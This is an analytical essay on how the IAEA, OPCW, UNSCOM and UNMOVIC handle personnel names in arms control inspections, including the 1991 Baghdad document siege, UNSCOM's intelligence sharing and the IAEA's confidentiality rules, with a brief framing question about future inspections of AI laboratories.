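# Confidentiality rules for personnel information in arms control verification, and whether they could serve AI agreements

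## How inspections come to hold people's names

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) are the two main international inspectorates for nuclear and chemical weapons. They send inspectors to check whether states keep their promises about these weapons. The IAEA runs safeguards, a system of accounting, inspection and analysis for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Every party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that has no nuclear weapons must accept safeguards (IAEA, 2022, *Safeguards Glossary*). Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's Technical Secretariat checks that states destroy their chemical weapons and that activities at civilian plants handling certain chemicals match what the state has reported.

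Arms control inspectors learn who runs the plants, who does the research and sometimes who designed the weapons. That knowledge can put people in danger, so both bodies have rules for keeping it confidential. Inspections of advanced AI development would raise the same problem, because inspectors in a laboratory would learn who works there.

### The working vocabulary

Verification starts with a declaration, a report that a state owes a treaty body or other parties on its sites, materials, activities or staff. According to guidance from DESNZ, the responsible British ministry, Britain sends the OPCW detailed declarations every year on plant sites that work with certain chemicals, and the OPCW then carries out inspections, which are visits to check a selection of declared sites around the world. The IAEA uses the word "inspection" more narrowly, for the activities by which inspectors verify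 that nuclear material under safeguards remains in peaceful use or is otherwise adequately accounted for.

A state can ask for managed access, which means agreed limits on what inspectors see at a site, so that they can check compliance without learning unrelated secrets. The IAEA's version comes from the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens what a state must report and where inspectors may go. The protocol was in force in 144 states at the end of 2025, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), which also reprints the model text. Under that text, a state can request managed access on three grounds: to keep proliferation-sensitive information from spreading, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, and to protect commercial secrets. The safety of individual scientists is not a separate ground, so a government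 worried about its staff would have to use one of these three. The preamble mentions "the rights of individuals", but none of the eighteen articles elaborates on them.

Information that reaches the inspectorate is classified by how much harm its disclosure would do, and the classification determines how staff must handle it. Under the OPCW's *Policy on Confidentiality* (2017), the factors include possible damage to a state, a firm, the Convention itself or "any national of a State Party", and whether disclosure would give somebody a selective advantage. Concern for an engineer's safety could therefore justify a higher marking among the OPCW's three levels. However, the state that supplies the information chooses the level, and the engineer has no say in it.

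Who may read a document depends on need to know, not just on its marking. A person may see confidential information only if a specific duty requires it, regardless of rank. The OPCW makes one large exception: every member state has an unconditional need to know whatever it requires to be sure that the others are complying, including the yearly declarations. A name that a government writes in its declaration may therefore reach many other governments without anyone breaking the rules.

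Dissemination means passing confidential information to authorised recipients inside the organisation and its member governments, while release means approved disclosure outside them, such as to the press or an unrelated international body. Any unauthorised disclosure is a breach of confidentiality, regardless of intent or harm.

### How names get into the files

States mostly declare material, buildings and equipment, but their declarations also tend to name contact persons so that the inspectorate knows whom to ask if it has questions. The contact for a specialised plant is likely to be one of its specialists.

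Research declarations can lead inspectors to individual scientists. The Additional Protocol, as reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, requires a state to describe in general terms the nuclear fuel cycle research that it funds, authorises or controls, and to say where it takes place, even if the work involves no nuclear material. The state must also make every reasonable effort to report private research on enrichment, reprocessing and some kinds of waste treatment. Neither declaration has to include names, but in a small field a topic and an address may be enough to identify the group leader. If the IAEA suspects that activities outside a declared site serve that site, it can also ask for "the identity of the person or entity carrying out such activities". Either a company's name or a scientist's would satisfy that wording.

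Inspectors come across many more names on site. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention tells plant operators that inspectors can ask questions and inspect records and documents. Gate logs show who came in and when, batch sheets and laboratory notebooks carry signatures, and somebody signs for the host state when the visit ends. Photographs of equipment can include a face or a badge. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* bars inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention from recording what they learn incidentally if it has no bearing on compliance. This rule protects canteen staff reasonably well, but gives less protection to the chief process engineer, whose identity may well bear on compliance.

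When inspectors interview someone, the person's name and statement end up in the same file. Inspectors investigating an alleged chemical attack have the right to interview possible victims, the medical staff who treated them, and eyewitnesses, under the part of the Convention reproduced in Acts Online's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*. A doctor who treated the wounded may have as much to fear from exposure as a weapons scientist.

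Occasionally an inspectorate asks a government for a list of personnel. Security Council resolution 1441 gave that right to UNMOVIC, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq alongside the IAEA before the 2003 war, and its chairman, Hans Blix, used it in a letter of 12 December 2002. Iraq answered on 28 December with more than 500 names from its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, as UN News reported in *Iraq gives UN list of scientists involved in producing weapons* (2002). A month later UNMOVIC had asked to interview 16 Iraqis in private but had not held one private interview, according to a statement that the IAEA (2003) published. The two most recent invitees had each insisted on having a witness in the room. The first government with power over the people on such a list is their own, and after the invasion UNMOVIC acknowledged that such interviews had always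 been somewhat problematic, because the people questioned might have been influenced by knowing what the regime wanted them to say.

Inspectors obtain some names without the state's cooperation. In Iraq in the 1990s, for example, they seized papers that included staff records. The IAEA also collects open sources, including academic articles, patents and conference proceedings, which normally name their authors. It also accepts "third party information" about a state, which other governments or individuals volunteer. This can include intelligence gathered by governments. A state cannot keep its scientists out of the IAEA's files by declaring no names, so rules about declarations can solve only part of the problem.

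### How names get out

The simplest way for a name to become public is for the organisation to authorise its publication. This breaks no rule, so confidentiality rules do not protect the person named. The IAEA (2002) published the press statement of 28 December 2002 that announced Iraq's list. The statement also gave the name and profession of an Iraqi metallurgist whom an IAEA team had interviewed the day before.

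Member governments can also leak information that the inspectorate passed on correctly but can no longer track. A report to a governing body, such as the IAEA's 2011 report on Iran, can disclose a scientist's name to many governments. Those governments have a duty to protect the information they receive, and the OPCW can ask them how they handle it but has no power to search a ministry.

Staff can also leak information for money, out of conviction or under pressure from the government of the country they will return to. OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, and under the OPCW's rules their underlying duty not to disclose continues after they leave. Hackers can steal information without a disloyal insider. A leaker usually passes on what he knows or can copy, but a hacker who gets into the right system may take the whole archive.

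People can also be re-identified, meaning that someone works out who they are from data that carry no name. If a declaration mentions an unnamed head of laser enrichment research in a particular town, anyone who can search a journal database may find the name within minutes. The OPCW warns in its policy that combining pieces of information can produce something more sensitive than any of the sources. It also stores data about plants under codes, so that a stray document does not identify the facility it describes. Such a code is not enough to hide a specialist, whose record of publications, patents and talks is already public and very nearly unique.

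These routes are hard to tell apart afterwards because the same name may appear in an inspectorate's database, the files of a dozen foreign ministries, the intelligence file that gave the inspectorate the name, and the byline of a published article. If the person named is later harmed, the fact that the inspectorate held the name is weak evidence that the name came from there, but the inspectorate would find it just as hard to prove that it didn't.

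### What disclosure can do

The mildest consequence for the person is a recruitment attempt. A foreign intelligence service that knows who works on what can offer a scientist money or a new life abroad. It can also threaten the scientist or their family, and the scientist's own government can do so just as easily. Sanctions freeze individuals' assets and stop them travelling, and the most severe consequence is assassination.

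These harms require different amounts of information. Putting someone on a sanctions list takes little more than a name and a connection to a programme. A recruiter wants to know about debts, grievances and travel plans, and a killer needs an address and a routine. A safeguards file is unlikely to contain any of these details, but an inspectorate's records can reveal whom to target by showing whose loss, among several hundred employees, would most harm the programme.

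A full staff declaration can harm the state in a different way, by revealing which specialities it has, at which sites and in what depth, and where the work depends on two or three people. A rival could use this information to plan sabotage, target export controls or estimate how fast a programme can move. Much of it would remain even if every name were removed. For example, a table showing forty chemists and one explosives engineer at a site protects the chemists' identities fairly well, but it reveals the site's weak point and leaves the engineer easy to find. A measure that protects individuals may therefore do little to protect the state, and governments may resist a declaration even if their scientists have no reason to fear it.

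A government with something to hide also has a strong reason to claim that it needs confidentiality to protect its scientists and other staff, and inspectors will often be unable to tell whether the claim is honest. The OPCW prohibits states from using confidentiality to conceal non-compliance. This rule is right in principle, but states and inspectors can still disagree about how it applies in hard cases.

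### Why inspectors ask about people at all

Nuclear safeguards depend on bookkeeping. Inspectors compare the amount of material in a plant's records with the amount physically there, and the difference is called material unaccounted for. Measurement error always produces some difference, so the IAEA tests whether it is larger than that error would explain. The usual limits are two or three standard deviations either side of zero. If the standard deviation for a plant is one kilogram, a shortfall of half a kilogram is well within the limits, but a shortfall of four kilograms is outside them and has to be explained.

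No such balance exists for knowledge, because sharing it creates no shortfall. An engineer who spends six months teaching a team at a secret site loses none of his knowledge, and his home laboratory's material accounts still balance. But his colleagues may notice that he was away. He might instead transfer to an institute with no obvious use for him, or stop publishing in the same spring as four colleagues. Such changes can point to a hidden programme before any material has gone missing, but inspectors can detect them only by following individuals. The changes can also have innocent explanations, so they are better treated as a reason to ask questions than as a finding.

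Early in 2003, Blix told the Security Council that Iraq's 2002 list had at first named about 400 experts in biological and chemical weapons, while reports of the previous UN mission had linked more than 3,500 people to those programmes, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The two figures may not cover the same population, since a person "linked" to a programme may have had a minor part in it years earlier. Still, the totals alone were enough to reveal a gap that Iraq needed to explain. Inspectors needed names to find out who was missing and to ask those people what they had worked on.

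Both inspectorates must require only the minimum information they need, so it is fair to ask whether any personnel declaration needs to list names. There are three alternatives. A role-based declaration lists posts and duties instead of names. An aggregated declaration gives only totals, such as the number of engineers at a site. An escrowed declaration is complete, names included, but the state fixes and seals it at the start and opens it only in part or under agreed conditions. The seal can be a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the document that fixes its content without revealing it.

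## Iraq in the 1990s: seized staff records and intelligence use of inspections

The inspectors who went into Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War had none of these alternatives. Security Council resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire, created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It gave the nuclear work to the IAEA's Director General, then Hans Blix, with UNSCOM's help. Iraq was supposed to declare everything, but it hid its nuclear weapons programme, so the inspectors searched for documents, some of which were about people.

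### The papers in the car park

On 23 September 1991 a team of 44 led by David Kay, an American on the IAEA's staff, made a surprise visit to a Baghdad building that held archives of Iraq's nuclear programme. The inspectors photographed what they could until the Iraqis expelled them. Iraqi officials promised to bring the material to the team's hotel, but several items were missing when it arrived, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership*. The next day the team went to a small records office nearby, collected a second set of papers and refused to give it back. Iraqi troops surrounded the compound. The inspectors spent four days in the car park, living in a bus and six cars and sleeping on the documents so nobody could take them.

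Both sides said that the papers included personnel records. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, told reporters that personnel files showed who the key scientists were and how many people the programme employed. Iraq had already complained to the Security Council that the team had exceeded its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1991). Two days later, in a CBS radio bulletin archived by Past Daily, Iraqi officials still maintained that the papers were mainly personnel records and did not prove there was a weapons programme. Since both sides agreed that the papers included personnel records, they probably did. But "mainly" suited Iraq's case, and the inspectors had also found a great deal about the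 weapons work itself.

The underlying disagreement was over whether staff files count as evidence about a weapons programme. Ekeus wanted them "to get a picture of the organization, how complex it is". Kay had seen on an earlier mission how much a single scientist could reveal. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with David Kay* (2000), he described a late-night meeting with Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who led the programme. Iraq was still denying that it had ever tried to build a bomb. Jaffar said it could have built one if it had wanted to, then explained how without being asked. Kay thought nobody could have got that much detail from a book. Staff files would show an inspector who else was worth talking to.

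In a letter that the United Nations circulated as *Carta de fecha 2 de octubre de 1991 dirigida al Secretario General* (1991), Iraq's foreign minister, Ahmed Hussein, wrote that Kay had insisted on information about employees' private and family lives, and on the names of those who had written scientific and technical reports. He said inspectors had opened personal letters, handled family photographs and photographed the number plates of staff cars. He also said that Kay worked for American intelligence, and that the purpose was to launch a campaign of terror against the staff and their families and to put their lives in danger.

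Hussein gave no example of a threat or an attack, and in the same letter he suggested that the inspectors had planted documents, so the letter is weak evidence of any plan to harm anyone. But if the details he gave were accurate, the team was collecting more than it needed for an organisation chart. An inspector can learn little about how a country enriches uranium from a number plate or a family photograph, which are much more useful to someone who wants to find or pressure an employee.

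Hussein had a stronger case when he complained about where the information went. During the stand-off the team reported its findings by satellite telephone directly to the US State Department, and the United Nations later apologised officially, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* (1992). Hussein claimed that Ekeus had told journalists that Washington now held more of the confidential information than the UN did. In a newspaper report reproduced as the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, an American official said that information from the documents, or copies of them, had reached the UN or the IAEA while the inspectors and the papers were still being held in a Baghdad car park.

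Stars and Stripes (1991) reported that on the Thursday the Security Council accepted an Iraqi proposal for an inventory, while the United States was moving Patriot missiles to the Gulf. Under the terms Ekeus described, the two sides would catalogue the paper documents together. The inspectors would copy their videotapes in front of Iraqi representatives and give Iraq a set. They would develop their photographs in Bahrain and tell Iraq what the pictures showed. The team drove out with the papers at dawn on Saturday.

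These terms protected Iraq against a later dispute over what the inspectors had taken. None limited who could read the personnel files or required anyone to black out names, although Iraq had already protested the copying of those files. A few days after the settlement, Hussein warned that lives were in danger. The IAEA kept the documents intact, according to a caption in its *Photo Gallery 3, Inspection Findings 1991-1998*. The next inspection team obtained Iraq's first formal, though incomplete, written acknowledgement of its nuclear work. The public record of the personnel files ends with the joint catalogue.

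### How UNSCOM came to share intelligence

UNSCOM depended on governments for its experts. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who succeeded Ekeus in 1997, explained the procedure in a Frontline interview, *Richard Butler*. UNSCOM would tell a range of governments that it needed, say, a biologist or two chemists, and would choose among the candidates they offered. Between 40 and 50 countries helped in some way, and many of the people they sent came from defence, scientific or intelligence agencies. Kay thought there was no other way, because a team looking for nuclear weapons needs people who know them, and the IAEA had very few.

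GulfLINK (1997), a US Defense Department archive of Gulf War papers, holds a record of one such loan. In July 1991 the US On-Site Inspection Agency asked the Air Force for four bomb-disposal specialists to support three UNSCOM inspections, one each for missiles, nuclear work and biological work. According to a participant's diary in the same archive, a departure that September was delayed by a day because five Americans still lacked the UN certificates that gave them "immunity and protection". An American airman with a certificate served as a UN inspector for a few weeks while remaining a member of the US Air Force.

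Governments also supplied leads from satellites, U-2 spy planes and defectors. UNSCOM set up an Information Assessment Unit to handle them and recruited Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, to help build it. He later led UNSCOM's investigations of how Iraq hid its weapons. In Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved*, Ritter said the UN had no photo interpreters, so UNSCOM had to borrow them from intelligence services. He insisted that the borrowed interpreters took orders only from Ekeus. When he found American help with the U-2 film inadequate, he took the film to Israel, with Ekeus's authority and written American consent to each request.

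Information also went back to the governments. The United States and Britain ran a secure facility in Bahrain, where Kay's teams received briefings before they entered Iraq. Kay also used it selectively for debriefings when they came out, and he said that Ekeus had told him to go there. Kay reasoned that analysts who work from photographs and fragments of intercepted conversation get a strange picture of a place, and that an inspector who has walked through the building can correct it, which makes the next lead better. He saw this exchange as necessary for getting good information, but it also meant that foreign intelligence services routinely learned what inspectors had seen.

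By the middle of the decade UNSCOM was collecting intelligence itself. It had concluded that the elite units guarding Saddam Hussein were also hiding weapons and documents from inspectors, so it began to intercept their communications. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that in 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial radio equipment into Iraq, recorded coded transmissions and delivered the recordings by hand to analysis centres in Britain, Israel and the United States. In 1998 an American device replaced this equipment. It sent its intercepts by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which relayed some of them back to UNSCOM, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*. The new route mattered because UNSCOM now saw only what the Americans chose to return,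 whereas inspectors who carried the recordings had at least known what they were handing over.

American technicians also allegedly ran a separate operation without UNSCOM's knowledge. In 1996 they installed equipment to transmit pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras to its Baghdad headquarters, and antennas hidden inside it picked up the Iraqi military's microwave traffic. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the Washington Post published this account on 2 March 1999, citing American officials.

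### Denials and admissions

Ritter resigned in 1998 and accused Washington of undermining the inspections. On 6 January 1999, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe, citing sources in the office of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather information on Saddam Hussein's security services. Butler responded, in a quotation collected by the Institute for Public Accuracy, "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not."

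American officials conceded more than Butler did. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that they acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the disarmament work, and denied working with the inspectors to overthrow the regime. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration also confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept the security services' coded radio traffic at UNSCOM's request. It gave no such confirmation about the hidden antennas. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not comment on whether UNSCOM had been unaware of it. In his Frontline interview, published that April, Butler retreated to saying that he could not know whether others had been "piggy-backing" on his organisation,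 and that it would have been wrong if they had.

The "by-product" defence is plausible, but it also points to the difficulty, because if the same men hide the missile parts and guard the president, inspectors who investigate the hiding also learn about his security. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq. Their targets included the home of Abid Hamid Makhmoud, the official who ran both the concealment effort and Saddam Hussein's personal security, according to a report archived by Global Policy Forum. Ritter said that Makhmoud was one of only three people who knew where the president slept. He also accused the United States of choosing its targets using sites he had identified as an inspector. Butler strongly doubted this, since the Pentagon had so many other sources. The bombing shows that a person whose work interests inspectors can be a military target for one of the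 governments that lend them, though it does not prove that an inspector's file led to the house.

### What UNSCOM's confidentiality rules covered

UNSCOM's main safeguard was an agreement, signed by each expert on loan, not to divulge information to unauthorised recipients while working for UNSCOM. When Frontline asked about the agreement, Butler volunteered that "of course" the experts would brief their governments when they went home, whether they were Russian, French or American. He maintained that UNSCOM had still leaked less than most of those governments did. That may be true, but a count of leaks would not include routine debriefings.

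Relying on staff lent by governments weakened the confidentiality rule. An expert's salary and next promotion came from home. A serving officer could hardly refuse to answer his superiors, who might well believe they were entitled to ask because they had supplied the lead that sent him to the site. UNSCOM could do little to an offender except send him back to the government that was receiving the information. Some former inspectors also wrote for the public. Within weeks of the car park siege, Iraq wrote to the Secretary-General about an article by Jean-Patrick Voudenay, a French expert who had served on the teams (United Nations, *Letter dated 31 October 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, 1991).

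Kay thought the physical protection of files was no better. He said anything classified in the UN system was about as secure as something printed in The Washington Post.

UNSCOM was much stricter about protecting information on its own inspectors. It ordered them not to speak to the press or reveal anything about their backgrounds, and in 1992 Ekeus reminded one team not to tell the Iraqis about their training or personal lives. The United Nations told the Los Angeles Times that this protected the inspectors and their families. Iraq had made the same argument about its scientists the year before. Kay thought the silence about inspectors did more harm than good, because it confirmed the Iraqis' suspicion that the teams were full of spies.

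### What UNMOVIC changed

Security Council resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999, two years after the IAEA adopted a new confidentiality regime. According to the Arms Control Association's *Shifting Priorities*, Annan nominated Ekeus to lead the new body, with strong American support, but the Council did not approve him and settled on Blix.

The resolution addressed divided loyalty by requiring UNMOVIC's staff to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to seek or accept instructions from any government. The United Nations employed them and paid them with money from Iraqi oil sales, so governments no longer provided inspectors free of charge. The resolution also called for recruitment from the widest possible range of countries. Blix said that UNMOVIC would still accept intelligence from governments and use it to choose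 sites, but would not report back to the services that had provided it.

The move from UNSCOM to UNMOVIC gave some protection to Iraqi engineers named in the files. UNSCOM's chairman had taken it for granted that inspectors would be debriefed in their home countries, whereas under UNMOVIC such a debriefing breached an inspector's duty to his employer. But inspectors could still remember names, and many people with the right skills would still return to government laboratories when their contracts ended.

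In April 2000 Kay doubted that UNMOVIC would receive the kind of information UNSCOM had depended on, because Blix had spoken as if he meant to rely entirely on the UN's own resources. The one-way rule also ruled out the corrections that, in Kay's experience, improved the next lead. Blix was accepting somewhat worse intelligence so that Iraq would find it harder to dismiss his inspectors as spies.

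## The IAEA's rules for confidential safeguards information

IAEA staff have had a duty of confidentiality since the organisation was founded in 1957, similar to the rule that barred UNMOVIC inspectors from briefing their own governments. Later rules added more detailed requirements, some for individual employees and others for the IAEA as an organisation, but they do little to restrict the governments that read its reports.

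Those governments act through two bodies. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, oversees safeguards and decides what to do when a state breaks its agreement. The General Conference brings all the members together once a year. The Director General runs the IAEA's staff, called the Secretariat, and reports to both bodies.

### What staff owe

Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute forbids the Director General and the staff to disclose any industrial secret or other confidential information they learn through their official duties. Under Staff Regulation 1.06, employees must not pass unpublished information to "any person or government" unless their duties require it or the Director General authorises it. They may not use it for private advantage, and they need the Director General's written approval to publish anything based on it. These obligations continue after they leave. Departing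 staff must affirm that they have kept no confidential safeguards documents and promise never to pass on the confidential information they learned.

Iran quoted or described all these rules in a letter to the Director General, Rafael Grossi, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Iran was complaining about leaks, so it had a reason to pick the strictest passages. But the IAEA would have noticed if Iran had misquoted the agency's rules, and the extracts from Iran's safeguards agreement closely follow the published model.

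The IAEA can discipline a serving employee who leaks confidential information, but it has much less power over a former employee, who may by then work for a government that wants that information.

### What the organisation owes

The IAEA also makes promises to each state it inspects. An early version, in the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), let the Board publish summarised lists of safeguarded items without asking the state concerned. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires comprehensive agreements covering all of a state's nuclear material, and the IAEA has based these on a 1972 model text that gives states a veto over publication.

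Paragraph 5 of the model agreement requires the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. The IAEA may not publish what it learns in carrying out the agreement, or pass it to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. It may give "specific information" to the Board, and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, but only to the extent necessary for the IAEA to fulfil its responsibilities. It may also publish "summarized information" on nuclear material if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree.

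The drafters were thinking about factories and materials, and their wording doesn't fit a scientist's name well. A name is hardly a commercial or industrial secret, so it has to count as "other confidential information". The exception for publication covers only nuclear material, so on the plain wording the IAEA has no right to publish a name it learned through safeguards, even if the Board votes for it.

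Under paragraph 8, the IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs to carry out its responsibilities. If a state regards some design information as particularly sensitive, it can ask inspectors to examine it on the state's premises. The documents then stay in the country, as long as inspectors can readily go back to them. Handling staff lists the same way would leave much less for a hacker to steal from the IAEA's files in Vienna. But this option covers only design information, so a state cannot use it for a list of employees.

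Article 7 of the Additional Protocol provides for managed access, and a state can indicate in its declaration where it expects to need it. But managed access must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that a location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state could probably cover the names on office doors, but it could not close off a corridor if inspectors needed to see what was at the end of it.

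Article 14 guarantees inspectors free communication with IAEA headquarters and regional offices, including by satellite. This communication must take due account of the need to protect commercially sensitive and design information. The article gives inspectors no right to report to anyone else. David Kay's team did so in 1991, when it telephoned its findings to the US State Department.

Article 15 requires the IAEA to maintain "a stringent regime" against disclosure. The regime must include principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for breaches and alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically.

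### The regime of 1997

The IAEA's Board endorsed the confidentiality regime before it approved the model protocol, which would require states to tell the agency about research, buildings and ten-year plans as well as nuclear material. Committee 24, the Board committee drafting the protocol, assumed that confidentiality rules would be in place first or at the same time. According to Iran's letter, the committee agreed the rules and the Board "generally endorsed" them in March 1997, as the annex to document GOV/2897. The Board approved the model protocol on 15 May.

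The Board had also asked for a fuller version by the end of the year. On 24 October the Secretariat sent all member states a draft supplement, and on 6 November a group of experts chaired by Steven McIntosh of Australia reviewed it. The Secretariat incorporated their comments, and the Board adopted the revised draft, GOV/2959.

Under these two documents, a state can ask the IAEA to classify a particular document as safeguards confidential, and the IAEA may never declassify it without that state's consent. This veto applies only to the document itself. If a member of staff repeats a fact from a confidential declaration in a report to the Board, the veto does not cover the report, because the IAEA wrote and marked it itself. Iran has tried to close this gap by repeatedly asking the Secretariat to treat everything it gathers during verification in Iran as confidential.

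*Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) says that the IAEA's Department of Safeguards classifies information and gives staff access on a need-to-know basis. Most work takes place on a general network with layered defences against intrusion. For "higher classification levels", which the document does not list, the department runs a separate environment with the same defences and no connection to the internet. The department had recently improved its ability to detect and respond to cyber-attacks because both criminal and targeted intrusion attempts were rising. It was also replacing the system that controls entry to its premises and expected to finish in early 2026.

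According to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), the safeguards department had 757 regular employees at the end of 2018. A written policy governed who could see what information, and a software tool managed staff permissions on the secure system. The department also had a working group on protecting information in the field, and it added a module on this to the course for new inspectors. Employees in other departments who handled safeguards information could take classes on classifying information, and the department tested its own staff with fake phishing emails.

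In both accounts the IAEA says much more about preventing breaches than about dealing with them. In 2018 the department opened 74 "condition reports", which cover security events as well as quality and safety problems. Internal audits produced 41 of them. Staff analysed the root causes and closed 11 reports by the end of the year. The IAEA did not say how many of the 74 involved security, or whether any involved a leak. Such a system may well catch a badly configured server, but a government that sees its secrets in a newspaper wants someone to investigate and tell it the result. In 2021 Iran asked the IAEA for a way to handle complaints about such leaks, and suggested a confidentiality commission like the OPCW's.

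### What research declarations ask about people

The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) provides a form for the descriptions of nuclear research that the Additional Protocol requires. States do not have to use the form, but nearly all those that had submitted declarations by 2004 had used it.

The form covers research on developing any of seven parts of the nuclear fuel cycle, such as enrichment, reprocessing or reactors, if the work does not involve nuclear material. Basic science is exempt. To decide whether a project counts, a state asks whether the research would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application relates to one of the seven parts. For example, measuring reaction rates to develop a reprocessing method counts, but similar chemistry for recovering a medical isotope does not.

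For each project, the state gives the part of the fuel cycle and the name and address of the organisation doing the work. It also gives the project's title and number, the government's connection with it, a description of the work, the aims and progress towards them, the intended application, and any partner organisation abroad. It can add comments in an optional column. None of these fields is for a person's name. Where several organisations share a project, the state should explain "who is doing what", but "who" here means the organisations. The forms for private research and for ten-year plans have no fields for people's names either.

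The IAEA has the right to ask who is carrying out activities near a declared site, which is the closest any provision comes to requiring a person's name. But the corresponding column in the form is only for the entity or organisation and whether it is private or under government control. The sample answers are two manufacturing companies and a state railway. A consultant working alone would presumably have to be named.

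The IAEA can learn something about teams over time from the form, even though it contains no names. When a project stops, the state should report it once more as terminated. The IAEA then knows that a group of enrichment specialists has lost its project, but not where they went.

Governments receive much more information about inspectors. Before an inspector can work in a country, the Director General must send its government the inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. If the government objects, the IAEA has to propose someone else.

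### One name from declaration to publication

The sample declarations in the guidelines are for an invented country, Ruritania. One of its government laboratories, the Advanced Projects Agency, is studying whether a laser method for separating stable isotopes could be adapted to enrich uranium. The entry lists the project number, RA-01-12, the street address and the building. To save time, an official might also type the name and telephone number of the physicist in charge into the comments column.

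Ruritania would now probably submit its declaration through the State Declarations Portal, a secure website that 127 states had joined by June 2025, according to the IAEA. Updates are due by 15 May each year. If an update does not mention an earlier entry, the IAEA assumes the entry is still valid, so the physicist's name will remain current until Ruritania changes it. Even then, the portal may still hold the old version, because it keeps a log of what the two sides have sent each other.

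In Vienna, the declaration goes to the division that handles Ruritania. A state evaluation group, made up of specialists from the Department of Safeguards, compares it with inspection results and other information, such as environmental samples and records of the country's purchases. If Ruritania has asked for the document to be safeguards confidential, the IAEA needs Ruritania's consent to declassify it. The evaluation group can still read it because its members need it for their work. If they have questions about the laser study, the IAEA can ask Ruritania for clarification, and the physicist is the obvious person to provide it.

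In an ordinary year, no one needs to pass her name any further. The Director General sends the Board an annual report on safeguards in all countries, with conclusions, statistics and costs. The Board normally releases only the opening statement and its background.

But suppose inspectors visit the laser laboratory and find particles of enriched uranium, although Ruritania declared that the project involved no nuclear material. If Ruritania cannot explain the particles, the Director General may write a separate report on the country. The report might mention the project and the building and say that the head of the study gave an unconvincing answer, and whoever drafts it decides whether to name her.

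The Secretariat distributes such reports through GovAtom, a website for member governments. Iran said that in 2021 GovAtom had more than 1,000 users from all the member states, including those with no seat on the Board, and that some users still had active accounts after leaving their countries' diplomatic missions. Iran did not explain where it got the figure, but even a few hundred readers would make a leak very hard to trace.

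Once the report is on GovAtom, the need-to-know rule does little to protect the physicist. The Statute and the Staff Regulations bind the IAEA's employees, and the safeguards agreement binds the IAEA, but none of them governs how a foreign ministry stores a report or deals with an official who gives it to a journalist. Iran argued that governments are responsible for protecting what they receive, but it could only ask the Director General to remind them of this.

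Restricted reports do become public. The cover of the 2018 implementation report is marked "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only", and the Secretariat asked the Board to release only the statement, background and summary. But the full text is on a public blog, Arms Control Law. The report includes the estimated cost of safeguards in each country, from €24,000 in Tuvalu to €18.6 million in Japan.

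Reports on countries under special scrutiny reach even more readers. The Director General addressed the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, and its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, to the UN Security Council as well as the Board. The Board can also make a report public, as it has done with reports on Iran. If it published the report on Ruritania, anyone could read the physicist's name, even though the declaration it came from would still be classified.

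### How much detail the Board needs

The safeguards agreement offers one protection before a report reaches GovAtom. Specific information may go to the Board only "to the extent necessary" for the IAEA to do its job. Iran reads this phrase narrowly. In the letter that the IAEA circulated, Iran argued that the Board does not need detailed information about its programme, in written reports or in technical briefings. It objected to figures for nuclear material in grams and to details of how facilities are built and run. It wanted the reports to contain only summarised information and maintained that the Board cannot publish them without Iran's consent.

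Iran has a good case on publication because the agreement requires the consent of the states directly concerned, which a Board decision cannot replace.

Its argument about what the Board may see is weaker because it applies the standard for publication to confidential reporting. The drafters allowed "specific" information to go to the Board and "summarized" information to go to the public. If the Board could receive only summaries, they would have had no reason to use two different words.

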